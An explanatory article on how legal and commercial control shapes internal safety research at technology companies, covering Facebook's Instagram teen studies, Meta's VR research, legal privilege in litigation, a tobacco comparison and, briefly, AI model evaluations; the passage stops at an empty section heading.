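# Independence of internal safety research at technology companies from legal and commercial control

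## What internal safety research is and who controls it

Internal safety research is work by a company's own staff to find out whether its products cause or could cause harm. At a social media company, it consists mostly of surveys, interviews and experiments on users. At an AI developer, it consists largely of tests on models and research into why they do things their makers did not intend. In both industries, the employer pays for the work, holds the data and decides who reads the results. Researchers are independent to the extent that they can still ask what they want, write down what they find and tell others about it. Much of the public argument about their independence goes back to a 2021 disclosure by Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta).

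### The Facebook documents

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 and worked first on civic misinformation, then on counterespionage. She released tens of thousands of pages of internal research and other documents, according to CNN's *Facebook whistleblower testifies company ‘is operating in the shadows’*. *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021), by the privacy organisation EPIC, reports that she filed complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and leaked documents to the Wall Street Journal.

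The Journal's story about Instagram, Facebook's photo-sharing app, appeared on 14 September 2021. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) described five presentations that company researchers had given over 18 months on teenagers' mental health. The researchers had run focus groups, online surveys and diary studies in 2019 and 2020. In 2021 they surveyed tens of thousands of people and matched the answers to Facebook's records of how long each person spent on Instagram and what they saw there. A slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." In a presentation from March 2020, the researchers reported that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made things worse when they were already unhappy with their bodies. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and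 6% of American users traced them to Instagram.

Facebook had taken a different position in public. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told Congress in March 2021 that the research he had seen suggested that connecting with people through social apps could benefit mental health. When two senators asked for the internal studies that August, Facebook sent a six-page letter that did not include them. The company said it kept such research confidential to "promote frank and open dialogue and brainstorming internally".

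Haugen testified before a Senate subcommittee on 5 October 2021. According to the printed transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), she said that Facebook "has repeatedly misled the public about what its own research reveals" on the safety of children, and that it consistently settled conflicts between profit and safety in favour of profit. She also said that the teams responsible for growth worked apart from the teams that studied harm, and that new growth projects regularly undid the safety teams' progress. She did not think Facebook had set out to build a destructive platform.

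Facebook questioned both Haugen as a witness and the interpretation of the data. Its spokeswoman Lena Pietsch said Haugen had spent less than two years at the company, had never attended a meeting with top executives and had said more than six times in her testimony that she did not work on the subject. *Mark Zuckerberg says he's 'proud of everything' Facebook does* (McGregor, 2021) reported this along with Zuckerberg's reply that the charge of putting profit over safety was "just not true". Pietsch's points weaken Haugen's testimony about how the company made decisions about Instagram, but they do little to discredit the slides, because other people wrote them.

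The objection to the data was more serious. In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Raychoudhury (2021), Facebook's head of research, replied that the survey asked people about Instagram's effect on a problem only if they had already reported having that problem. "One in three" therefore meant one in three of the girls with body-image troubles, and on 11 of 12 problems, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The table gives the published figures for five of the twelve problems. The "worse" shares for body image and suicidal thoughts are the remainder after subtracting the other two columns.

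| Problem the girls reported | Instagram made it better | No effect | Made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |

The samples were also small. Facebook noted in its annotated copy of the slides that fewer than 150 teenage girls, spread over six countries, answered the body-image questions. The famous one-third figure therefore represents fewer than fifty girls. The figures on suicidal thoughts came from a survey of 1,296 American and 1,309 British teenagers. Sixteen of them, or 0.6%, said they had such thoughts and felt that these began on Instagram. The chart with the 6% and 13% figures left out teenagers who reported problems but said that none began on Instagram. Facebook estimated that this omission alone roughly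 doubled the percentages.

Outside researchers shared some of these doubts. Candice Odgers, a psychologist, told NPR (*Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think*, 2021) that most teenagers will say social media harms them if asked, while studies that connect their use to objective measures find little or no relation. In a nationally representative survey of young people by Vicky Rideout, an independent researcher, 43% said social media usually made them feel better when they were depressed, stressed or anxious, and 17% said it usually made them feel worse.

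Facebook was right about the denominators, and right that none of this research measured cause and effect. But even after the correction, the first row of the table shows that girls with body-image problems said "worse" more often than "better", which is the finding Facebook's researchers had put in their headline. The Journal had also written that the slide concerned girls "who experience the issues", though a reader could easily miss it. The two slide decks that Facebook released both dated from autumn 2019 and did not include the far larger surveys of 2021, which matched answers to behaviour. The decks are weak evidence about teenagers but better evidence about who controls the research, because for two years nobody outside the company could have debated these findings.

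### Model tests as safety research

Internal safety research at AI developers includes model evaluations and alignment research. In a model evaluation, staff give a model tasks under controlled conditions to learn what it can do and what it tends to do. Alignment researchers look for ways to make models act as their developers intend.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, responded to failures that its existing tests had not caught. Staff saw the failures during limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks. The company paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added monitoring and then restored limited access. In August 2026 OpenAI told Axios that, after internal evaluations, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a coming model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing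 cyber capabilities*, 2026). It expanded safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Four weeks later it released GPT-6 Astra, and its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model had reached the Critical level and that the company had strengthened the protections. OpenAI acted on an unwelcome result and published it, but it had also run the tests, set the threshold for "critical" and chosen the release date.

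AI developers also study their products in use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments, along with model evaluations and outside research.

### The six stages of a study

A study at either kind of company goes through six stages: choosing the question, collecting the data, analysing the data, writing up the results, circulating them inside the company, and publishing or acting on them. Someone other than the researcher can intervene at each stage.

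Researchers at a company usually need someone's approval to study a question. *Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) described the company's procedure at the time. An employee proposed a study to a research lead, who could speed through routine product tests but sent anything about a particular age group or a deeply personal subject to a group of five people with experience in fields that included law and policy. These studies began only when the full group agreed that the benefits, including those to Facebook, were clear. A study of teenagers and self-harm would have gone to that group, and any one member could have held it up.

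Executives can also control safety research through staffing, which is a blunter method. Haugen told the senators that her counterespionage team could handle a third of the cases it knew about, and that such understaffing discouraged people from building better detection, because it would only have turned up more cases. In July 2026, OpenAI's management split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and gave its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. Nobody appears to have lost a job, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, but no single team now assesses all of these risks.

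To collect data, researchers depend on the product managers who run the app and on the lawyers and privacy staff who decide which records they may use. The best-observed case is a study of the 2020 election by outside academics and Meta staff. Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, interviewed Michael Wagner, a journalism professor who observed the project for three years. The academics controlled the design and the interpretation. Meta kept the raw data, could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and did not let the academics devise new platform changes to test. One team asked for data on who follows whom and was refused, then learned after a journal had accepted its paper that Meta was supplying some network data for another paper in the same project. Wagner could not tell whether this was reticence or a misunderstanding. In 2025, Jason Sattizahn,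 a former Meta researcher, made a much harsher allegation, telling a Senate panel that the company had demanded he stop gathering data on emotional harm to women in virtual reality; Meta called the claims at that hearing "nonsense", as Roll Call reported in *Whistleblowers tell Senate panel Meta hid VR harms*.

Seemingly technical choices in analysis, such as which respondents to count and what score is a failure, can make a product look better just as easily as worse. Such choices turned a count of sixteen teenagers into figures of 6% and 13%, which made the product look worse. Product managers influence these choices because they are responsible for the measures by which a company judges its features, and executives do because they approve the thresholds.

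Lawyers and communications staff are most directly involved in the text when researchers write up a study. In legal review, company lawyers examine a planned or finished study and may ask for changes or stop it. In 2019, Instagram researchers wrote blunt causal headlines and used the word "harm". In 2021, the company's annotators called some of that language "myopic" and added that "evaluating harm really isn't the purpose of the study". The annotations were published beside the original slides, so anyone could compare them. If a reviewer had asked for the same changes before the researchers finished the slides, no outsider would know. Meta tightened its research rules after 2021.

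Research circulated inside Facebook through an internal message board and live presentations that the company calls "read-outs". Managers can decide who attends and what they see; the presenters of the October 2019 deck kept one section hidden. Staff cited the Instagram findings in a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg, but getting colleagues to take the findings seriously was harder. A former researcher told Wells and colleagues, "We're standing directly between people and their bonuses."

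Executives decide separately whether to publish research and whether to act on it, often with communications staff involved. In a test called Project Daisy, Facebook hid the "like" counts on posts, which teenagers had said made them anxious. The test found no change in overall well-being. Facebook still offered the feature to users in May 2021, after senior executives had argued to Zuckerberg that it would make the company look good. Instagram's head publicly acknowledged that it had not changed much about how people felt. In the election project, Meta wanted to release a statement by its executive Nick Clegg before the papers appeared, but held back when the academics objected. Wagner judged that some of the statement's claims went further than the papers did.

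### What independence can mean

People who call for independent research inside companies may want any of four freedoms: to ask a question, to record the answer as found, to report it to superiors who can act on it, and to publish it. A researcher can have some of these without the others. Facebook's Instagram team asked uncomfortable questions, recorded the answers in strong language and got them to the chief executive. It plainly lacked the freedom to publish. The team may also have had less freedom to ask questions than this suggests, because the slides Haugen copied came from studies that took place and would not show which proposals reviewers had rejected. Wagner called the election project "independence by permission". He found its studies rigorous and trustworthy but declined to call the project a model, because Meta decided whether to grant that permission.

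Companies have good reasons to hold some of these freedoms back. One is privacy, since a teenager who reports suicidal thoughts in a survey has not agreed to make them public. Davis (2021), in *Testimony of Antigone Davis*, told senators as Facebook's head of safety that the company would look for ways to be more open while protecting participants' confidentiality and "giving our researchers space to do their work". Haugen thought the company stretched the privacy argument too far, and in *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021) she asked for full access to data for research that Facebook does not direct. Privacy cannot have been much of an obstacle to releasing summary slides, at least, since Facebook published two decks about two weeks after the Journal's story, with the presenters' names blacked out.

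Security matters more at AI developers, where a full account of how a model finds unknown software flaws would help attackers. Accuracy matters at every company. A careful reviewer in 2019 would have fixed the chart on suicidal thoughts, and the researchers should have thanked them for it. But when someone asks researchers to soften a causal claim, they can't tell from the request whether that person is concerned about statistics or lawsuits.

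The law gives companies further reasons to care what researchers write. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents, so a slide meant for a product team can become evidence against the company. Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, which gives it a motive to involve lawyers in research early. A non-disparagement agreement is a contract term that forbids a current or former employee to criticise the company. It can keep a researcher quiet about findings that the company could not have kept out of court.

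## How legal review changes a study

The fullest public account of legal review at a technology company concerns Meta's research on virtual reality. In May 2025, four current and former employees gave Congress a joint statement and thousands of pages of internal documents about this research. They alleged that Meta had used lawyers to screen, edit and sometimes veto studies of young people's safety in order to "establish plausible deniability", according to The Washington Post's *Meta suppressed research on child safety, employees say* (2025). Two more researchers submitted sworn statements about other matters at Meta. All six also filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, according to their lawyers' announcement, Whistleblower Aid's *Multiple Company Whistleblowers Expose Meta for Repeatedly Covering Up Dangers to Kids* (2025).

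Two former Meta researchers testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee on 9 September 2025. Jason Sattizahn had led research on user safety in VR, and Cayce Savage had led research on young VR users. Meta called their allegations false. Some of the allegations rest on surviving slides and messages and others on the researchers' memories, so the evidence is much stronger for some stages of a study than for others.

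### Meta's research rules after 2021

Both witnesses dated the change to the months after Haugen's disclosure. In October 2021, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would keep doing research "because it's the right thing to do", and said he was resisting the habit of companies that avoid looking too closely at their products. Six weeks later, Meta's lawyers gave Reality Labs researchers a slide presentation about "sensitive" topics, including children, race, elections and harassment. The Washington Post obtained a copy. The lawyers offered two ways to "mitigate the risk". Researchers could do the most sensitive work under attorney-client privilege, which meant copying lawyers on every email, having them review all findings, and sharing them only with people who needed to know. Researchers could also avoid words such as "illegal" and leave legal conclusions to the lawyers.

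In a January 2023 memo, Meta's legal team said that research might need legal privilege if its results posed "heightened regulatory, legal or media risk". The team told researchers to consider whether their survey questions would elicit accounts of bad experiences or safety concerns and, if so, to reframe the questions or flag the study for closer review. In March 2023, Meta promoted new company-wide rules for approving research into social issues, and explained in an internal FAQ that it now had to balance its "culture of openness" against the risks of doing and sharing sensitive research.

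Meta does not deny that it changed the rules. It told the Post that it wanted accurate, high-quality research that product teams would use. It also said that its lawyers had long worked with researchers and that explaining privilege to them was not controversial. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, Savage (2025) gave senators a different account of the purpose. Research managers and her assigned lawyer had told her that the changes would "protect" researchers if someone leaked their work, and the lawyers had also said that the changes would "mitigate risk" to Meta. She added that lawyers aren't qualified to judge the quality of research, and that if quality had been their aim, they would have advised on method instead of ruling out topics.

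### Topics and questions

Most simply, a lawyer can refuse to allow a study. In *Statement of Cayce Savage*, Savage (2025) told the subcommittee that a lawyer scrutinised everything she did and decided what she could research. She said she was not allowed to investigate what kinds of harm children suffered in VR, and felt she would risk her job by pressing the matter.

Savage ran into the same obstacle on Project Salsa, Meta's plan to open its headsets to children aged 10 to 12. She asked to interview children of that age, but says her lawyer took several months to identify any way to do it and never gave permission. Meta says it consulted children and their parents as it created the new accounts. Both statements could be true if other people did the consulting, but Savage was then the only researcher assigned to young VR users.

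Savage turned to public app reviews instead. The documents given to Congress include a 59-page compilation of hundreds of allegations of grooming, bullying and simulated sexual acts, drawn from app reviews and Facebook groups about VR. Meta did not respond to the Post's questions about that document. Savage told senators that she had used the reviews to learn what kinds of harm children encountered. Reviews can show this, but not how often the harm happens, because people who post complaints are not a representative sample. When a senator asked her what proportion of children were exposed to sexual content or abuse, she could only estimate, largely from her own time in the headset, that any child in a social VR space would encounter something very inappropriate. A survey might have confirmed her estimate or shown it to be far too high.

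A lawyer delayed another study that was later cancelled, but the available accounts don't show that a lawyer stopped it. Savage had proposed Project Horton to find out how Meta could better establish users' real ages, and the chief technology officer approved it with a budget of about $1 million. In December 2022, a lawyer said it needed further review by senior leaders, and it was cancelled shortly before the holidays. Savage told senators that she got no explanation, while the Post reported that a manager had cited the budget. Meta says the leaders of the research team dropped the study because the company was already developing parental controls and a scheme that asked users to confirm their birth dates. Savage replied that the parental controls were already public when Horton won approval. The birth-date scheme proved a poor substitute for the study, as only 41% of users gave the same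 date as before when Meta ran it.

### Data the company chose not to have

Lawyers can still narrow what a study collects after it is approved. The best evidence is a set of messages from 2023. A researcher told the lawyer assigned to the VR team that parents kept mentioning in surveys that their children used the family headset. The lawyer offered to help him frame the questions "so as to avoid these types of responses". She wrote that the team should generally avoid collecting data that showed children under 13 in VR "due to regulatory concerns". The following year, she advised him to word another study so that participants "do not volunteer information about users under 13".

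Meta told The Washington Post that the lawyer was helping the researcher meet the approved aim of his study, which did not involve information about children under 13. That is a reasonable explanation, since a company should not collect data about children that a study doesn't need. But the lawyer had written that this was the general approach, and she cited regulators as the reason.

Members of the U.S. Senate (2025), citing the researchers' declarations, wrote that staff similarly could not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image. Those were the subjects of the Instagram research that Haugen had released.

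*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025) describes a survey of adults in which 44% of VR users said they had experienced harm in the previous three weeks. Harm was a broad category that included rudeness (reported by 39% of users), racism (17%) and physical sexual advances (14%). Harm in VR caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn says a Meta lawyer then demanded that he remove the questions about emotion and psychological well-being from future surveys. He recalls that when he objected, she answered, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

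A careful reviewer could have objected that this survey relied on self-reports and that a headline of 44% would mislead anyone who took "harm" to mean assault. Reporting severe and mild incidents separately and asking better questions about distress would have addressed these objections. Removing the questions made it impossible to check the result.

Meta also put outside contractors between itself and the data. Sattizahn told senators that lawyers required this so that the data could be erased if it proved "too sensitive". One researcher's notes from a January 2023 meeting give some support to his account. According to the notes, the lawyer wanted a contractor to tell participants not to share personal stories of harm. She also wanted to see the contractor's written report over a shared screen before Meta received it.

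### The German interview

The most serious allegation is that Meta destroyed evidence it had already collected. In April 2023, Sattizahn and a colleague visited a family in western Germany. The mother said she did not let her sons interact with strangers in VR. Her teenage son then said that adults had repeatedly propositioned his brother, who was under 10. According to both researchers, their boss later ordered the deletion of the recording and all written notes of the teenager's comments. Meta's internal report included German parents' and teenagers' fears of grooming but left out the teenager's claim about his brother.

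Sattizahn says the reason he heard was that the data was "too risky". Meta neither confirmed nor denied the events, but said any such deletion would have been meant to comply with the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because a company must delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verifiable consent. Sattizahn answered that the mother had consented in a contract before the interview, joined in the conversation and asked to return to the subject. He and Savage also argued that neither law applied, since nobody had interviewed the younger boy or recorded details that identified him.

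They are probably right about COPPA, which governs online services that collect personal information from children. Their argument about the GDPR is weaker, because that law covers information about any identifiable person, whoever supplies it, and a boy whose mother and brother are on the recording may well be identifiable. Privacy could have been a good reason to delete the recording, depending on what the mother had agreed to. But privacy doesn't easily explain how Meta handled the report. The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous information, and Meta could have recorded that one teenager described advances to a younger child without saying who or where they were.

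Meta's explanation is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 messages about parents' survey answers. In them, the lawyer told the researcher that he could not legally delete data he had already collected, because the FTC was investigating the company. The FTC had sent Meta a demand for information about children's privacy in March 2022, more than a year before the German interview. Still, the researchers say their boss gave the order in Germany, and it is not clear whether a lawyer advised it.

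### Analysis, wording and readers

There is less evidence about how legal review affects analysis. Sattizahn says lawyers often told him not to analyse data in particular ways because the results might make Meta's products look harmful. This could be the hardest form of control to detect, since the data and the report both remain and only the analysis that might have shown harm is missing.

In the printed transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026), Sattizahn testified that lawyers opened a finished report with him and told him to remove particular slides and lines. Researchers had to delete the underlying data within 90 days to protect participants, so a finding cut from a report would soon be lost. He also said that Meta told him to present harms as problems of the whole VR industry, although his data concerned Meta's users. If so, the change took the claim further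 beyond the evidence.

Other changes were milder. In January 2022, an employee reported that children were driving adults away from Horizon Worlds, which was then open only to adults. A company official advised colleagues who shared the finding to write "alleged minors with young sounding voices who may be underage" instead of "kids". The official had a point, because a voice does not prove anyone's age, though the suggested phrase is absurd. The employee had relied on app reviews, which Meta told the Post are also not a reliable source on users' ages.

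Meta told the Post that lawyers never edit research results and cannot approve or reject a study, and that they only give advice while research leaders decide. Savage called this "wholly untrue" and said she had seen lawyers reject topics, edit survey questions and remove information from reports. Sattizahn testified that his manager agreed with one of his objections but told him to follow the lawyers anyway. He also alleged that lawyers warned researchers of "negative outcomes" if they ignored the advice. The two sides may partly be describing the same events in different terms, since a lawyer can stop a study without any formal power if managers always accept the lawyers' advice.

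Lawyers also controlled who could read a report. Under the 2021 guidance, researchers were to share privileged findings only with people who needed them, and both witnesses said that lawyers decided who those people were. A dispute over four Meta documents on teenage mental health later tested how far privilege goes in court. Within the company, limiting readers means that a designer working on a similar feature may never hear of a problem the research found. Savage recalls a Facebook researcher who gave her a thorough document on the bullying of children and asked her not to say where she got it.

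Sattizahn says that when he joined in 2018, researchers contributed slides to safety presentations for Zuckerberg. After 2021, he says, managers stopped telling researchers whether Zuckerberg had seen their work, because they did not want a record of him reviewing sensitive information.

By the time executives decide what to publish and what to fix, the earlier changes have limited what they can know. Sattizahn says researchers often lacked the explicit evidence they needed to argue for safety features. Savage says Meta could state in 2023 that it had no record of large numbers of underage VR users because it had avoided collecting that information.

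When asked at the hearing what reason the lawyers gave, Sattizahn said they had told him dozens of times that certain data was too risky to have, because an outside audit would reveal that Meta knew about the harm. The written messages about "regulatory concerns" are consistent with his account but far less explicit.

### What 180 approved studies can show

Meta replied more broadly that the researchers had relied on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". Its spokeswoman Dani Lever said the company stood by its research team's "excellent work" and was dismayed to see it mischaracterised. She said Meta had used research to develop protections such as parental supervision tools and default settings that let teenagers communicate only with people they know. After the hearing, Meta told Roll Call that the claims came from documents leaked selectively to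 support a false story, and that it had never banned all research with young people.

Briefly's *Meta curbed research about VR safety risks to kids, whistleblowers say* reports Meta's statement that it had approved nearly 180 Reality Labs studies "on social issues, including youth safety and well-being" since the start of 2022, or about four a month. The figure is good evidence against a total ban, and it shows that people at Meta were willing to approve sensitive research fairly often. However, the whistleblowers had complained of restrictions, not a total ban, and Sattizahn says they carried out many of the 180 studies themselves under those restrictions.

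The number also omits most of the information needed to judge the allegation. It counts approvals, but an approved study may never take place, as Project Horton shows. It excludes proposals that Meta refused and studies that researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal. "Social issues" is a broad category, and perhaps only some of the studies involved children. A study would count the same whether or not a lawyer had removed its questions about emotional harm. Meta could settle much of the argument by publishing how many studies on each topic were proposed, refused, altered and completed, with the reasons.

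### The tobacco precedent

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had sued the tobacco companies as Connecticut's attorney general, told the hearing that the parallel with Meta was "indisputable". The closest comparison is with Brown and Williamson, an American cigarette maker, and its British parent, BAT. *Lawyer Control of Internal Scientific Research to Protect Against Products Liability Lawsuits*, by Hanauer, Slade, Barnes and colleagues, analyzed the two companies' internal documents in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1995. Brown and Williamson's lawyers feared that smokers who sued the company would obtain BAT's research on smoking and disease through discovery.

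The methods were similar at several stages. One Brown and Williamson lawyer wanted lawyers involved in BAT's work on smoking and health from the start, much as Sattizahn and Savage describe having to clear their plans with an assigned lawyer. BAT's laboratories and contractors did much of the sensitive research overseas, at a distance from the American company, and Sattizahn says Meta used vendors for a similar purpose. The tobacco lawyers advised scientists on language that could hurt the company in court. They also planned to route research reports through lawyers so that the company could claim legal protection for them, which resembles the instruction in Meta's 2021 slides to copy lawyers on emails. In 1985, a company lawyer proposed removing scientific documents from the files as "deadwood" and shipping them to England. The closest allegation against Meta is the German deletion, which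 concerned a single interview.

The comparison between Meta and the tobacco companies fails in some important respects. The tobacco lawyers wrote down their aims in memos, whereas the clearest statements of motive at Meta come from Sattizahn's memory. The research that worried the tobacco lawyers was largely chemistry and animal experiments, so children's privacy was not at issue. Tobacco companies also coordinated their legal and scientific strategy. Sattizahn, who had worked at Sony PlayStation and knew people at Google, told senators that he had not heard of such deference to lawyers anywhere but Meta.

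The Meta case is more worrying than the tobacco case because outsiders can't fully replace the company's research. Scientists outside the tobacco industry could study smokers without the companies' help, and by the 1950s they had linked smoking to lung cancer. Outside researchers can survey families about VR, but they can't match the answers to Meta's records of what users did or which safety tools they used, so if Meta stops asking a question that depends on those records, nobody else can answer it.

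### Telling editing from suppression

Lawyers have good reason to change some studies. They can remove a researcher's mistaken claim that the company broke the law, require a parent's consent for a child to take part, or delete a person's name. These changes protect people or make the report more accurate, without depriving the company of any knowledge it was entitled to have.

A lawyer's change to a study counts as editing if a colleague with full access to the company's records could still find the result and investigate it further. It counts as suppression, whatever the motive, if the question, the data or the result is gone and the company has no other way to get it. The table applies this test to the changes at Meta, taking the researchers' accounts as true, and adds one alternative the company could have chosen in Germany.

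| Change | What a colleague could still learn | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the word "illegal" out of a report | What the researchers found | Editing |
| Replace "kids" with "alleged minors with young sounding voices" | That users heard voices they took for children's | Clumsy editing |
| Delete the German recording but keep an anonymous account (the alternative) | That a teenager reported advances to a young child | Editing |
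| Delete the German recording and leave out the claim | That families feared grooming | Suppression |
| Drop survey questions about emotional harm | The earlier result, with no way to follow it up | Suppression |
| Keep information about children under 13 out of a survey | Depends on whether another study may ask | Unclear from one study |

The last row is the difficult one, and Meta's defence is strongest there. A survey of adults about some other subject does not need to record a child's age, and a lawyer who keeps that data out may simply be doing her job. But if lawyers give the same advice on every survey and also refuse the study designed to count children, the company never finds out how many there are. Each decision can look reasonable even when their combined effect is suppression, so the test has to cover all the studies on a subject together.

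Privacy law can also require a company to give up useful data. Evaluators can then check whether the company looked for a lawful way to keep the knowledge, such as asking for consent or recording only anonymous facts. They can also ask whether the lawyer would have wanted the same change if the result had been flattering. A rule against naming children easily passes this test, but a rule against asking about distress fails it if the company adopted the rule just after a survey found distress.

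To apply any of this, someone needs the original proposal, the first draft and the reason for each change. A company could routinely keep these records, but its lawyers would have reason to advise against it, because a plaintiff could demand them in discovery.

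## When lawyers' advice about research stays secret

Attorney-client privilege largely determines whether a plaintiff learns why a lawyer changed a study. Three courts have applied the privilege to the same four documents, in which Meta researchers told one another what lawyers had advised about studies of teenagers. A judge in Washington, D.C., ordered Meta to hand the documents over. A federal judge and a state judge in California let Meta keep the advice secret.

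### What privilege covers

The traditional definition of attorney-client privilege has eight parts, which Judge Yvonne Williams set out in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (2025). A client must have sought legal advice from a lawyer acting as a lawyer, and the communication must have served that purpose and stayed confidential. The client can then refuse to disclose it indefinitely, unless they waive the protection. The side claiming privilege must prove that it applies.

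In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court considered which employees' communications with a company's lawyers are privileged. Lawyers for a drug maker had sent managers a questionnaire about payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. A lower court had protected only the communications of senior executives who could act on the lawyers' advice. The Supreme Court extended the privilege to lower-level employees because they often have information the lawyers need. A junior researcher's conversation with a company lawyer can therefore be privileged, and so can a message in which she passes the advice to a colleague.

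The privilege belongs to the company, so a researcher cannot waive it by revealing the lawyers' advice. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) applied this rule in a case about AI training. A Meta employee named Dettmers had revealed advice from the company's lawyers in messages to EleutherAI, an outside research group. The court held that the messages were privileged to begin with and that the power to waive the privilege belonged to Meta.

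Under *Upjohn*, privilege protects what people tell their lawyers but not the underlying facts, so the tax authorities could still question the same managers about the payments. Likewise, a researcher whose survey finds that a feature upsets teenagers can't make the finding secret by emailing it to a lawyer. Plaintiffs can demand the survey data and ask her under oath what she found. This limit on privilege helps plaintiffs less if a lawyer persuaded her not to run the survey, because then there is no finding to ask about.

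Company lawyers also give a lot of advice that isn't legal. To decide whether a communication is privileged, federal courts in California look at its primary purpose, but courts elsewhere use other tests. Stanfel and Yu (2026), in *Navigating Privilege Law Patchwork In Dual-Purpose Comms*, noted that the Supreme Court had declined to settle the disagreement nearly three years earlier.

### Copying a lawyer on the message

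This uncertainty gives employees a reason to involve a lawyer whether or not they need one. In March 2022, the US Justice Department accused Google of encouraging this and asked the court hearing its antitrust case over internet search to sanction the company for a training programme called "Communicate with Care". The department said the programme had taught employees to add a lawyer to sensitive emails, mark them as privileged and ask for legal advice, and that in many cases the lawyer never replied. Google answered that, like other companies, it taught its staff about privilege and when to seek legal advice. Judge Amit Mehta declined to impose sanctions.

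Meta's lawyers gave researchers similar instructions in 2021. Copying a lawyer on a message or labeling it privileged does not by itself make it privileged. David Levine, a law professor, told the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, that some company lawyers announce before a meeting that it is privileged, but a court still has to look at the meeting's purpose (*Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight*, 2026).

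Even a weak claim of privilege can delay a plaintiff for months. The company lists the withheld documents in a privilege log with a short description of each, and the plaintiff has to decide from the descriptions which claims to challenge. In March 2026, plaintiffs suing Meta in federal court complained that it had dropped its privilege claims over more than 73,841 documents months after fact discovery had closed, and said they would seek sanctions, according to Law360's *In re: Social Media Adolescent Addiction*. In September, Law360 reported, lawyers for injured users asked for a special master, an outsider who works for the court, to check Meta's privilege claims. Companies in large cases often withhold documents in bulk and check them properly later, so the number alone is not proof of bad faith. But a plaintiff who receives a document that late may have lost the chance to question its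 author.

### Work product and documents handed over by mistake

Material that a party or its lawyers prepare for litigation, called work product, has its own protection from disclosure. A lawyer's notes on how plaintiffs might use a company's survey would be work product, but the survey itself is not if the company ran it to improve an app. An opponent can sometimes get the factual parts of work product by showing that it substantially needs them and has no other reasonable way to get the same information. Judges almost never order lawyers to reveal their opinions about a case.

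A company can also try to claw back privileged material it has already handed over by notifying the other side, which must then return the material or set it aside until a judge decides. Meta did this in an earlier antitrust suit. The plaintiffs disputed its claim that several emails were privileged, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California addressed the dispute in its *Order re Dispute re Defendant's August 20, 2021 Clawback Notice*.

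The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law, alleging that the company misled the public about harm to young users. Meta began handing over documents in January 2024. Between March and August 2025, the District's lawyers noticed four documents about teenagers that seemed to contain legal advice and told Meta, which clawed them back as privileged communications and work product. The District then had to argue partly from memory, and its motion refers to "the District's recollection" of what the researchers had written. If Meta's reviewers had caught the documents before releasing them, the District would probably never have known what to ask for.

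### When privilege gives way

Courts protect legal advice partly so that lawyers can talk their clients out of breaking the law. Williams quoted an old remark that about half of a decent lawyer's practice is telling would-be clients that they are "damned fools and should stop". When a client instead uses the advice to break the law, that reason for secrecy no longer applies, and the client loses the privilege under the crime-fraud exception.

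In the District of Columbia, a challenger invoking the crime-fraud exception must show probable cause that the client consulted a lawyer to get help with a crime or fraud, and that someone then misused the lawyer's advice or services. Law360's *Revisiting The Crime Fraud Exception After Key Trump Cases* (2024) explains that the client's intent is what counts. A company will normally keep its privilege if it asks whether a plan is lawful before acting, but not if it seeks advice to carry out a fraud, even if the lawyer suspects nothing.

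The crime-fraud exception also requires that the wrongdoing be ongoing or in the future. In a suit over Meta's use of books to train AI models, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Discovery Order* (2025) that the plaintiffs had not shown that the exception covered a document written after the alleged crime was complete.

Courts differ on how much proof they require. Some require probable cause, meaning enough evidence to "warrant a reasonable and prudent person in the belief" that the communication furthered a crime or fraud. Others ask for a "prima facie" case or a "reasonable basis", which Law360 describes as arguably easier to meet. Some require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the wrong is more likely than not. The federal appeals court that covers California has used this stricter standard.

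Challengers can hardly prove any of this without seeing the documents, so judges often read them privately. In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the Supreme Court allowed this if the challenger first gives a good reason to think the documents may reveal a crime or fraud. *Definition and Application the Crime-Fraud Exception to A-C Privilege* (Berman, 2025) describes an October 2025 case in which a federal court in Kansas read 46 documents, applied the exception and ordered the release of redacted passages.

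The exception also covers work product. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2022) first found that privilege or work product protected most of the documents at issue, which belonged to John Eastman, a lawyer who had advised Donald Trump. It then considered whether the exception required Eastman to disclose them anyway.

### The same messages in Washington and California

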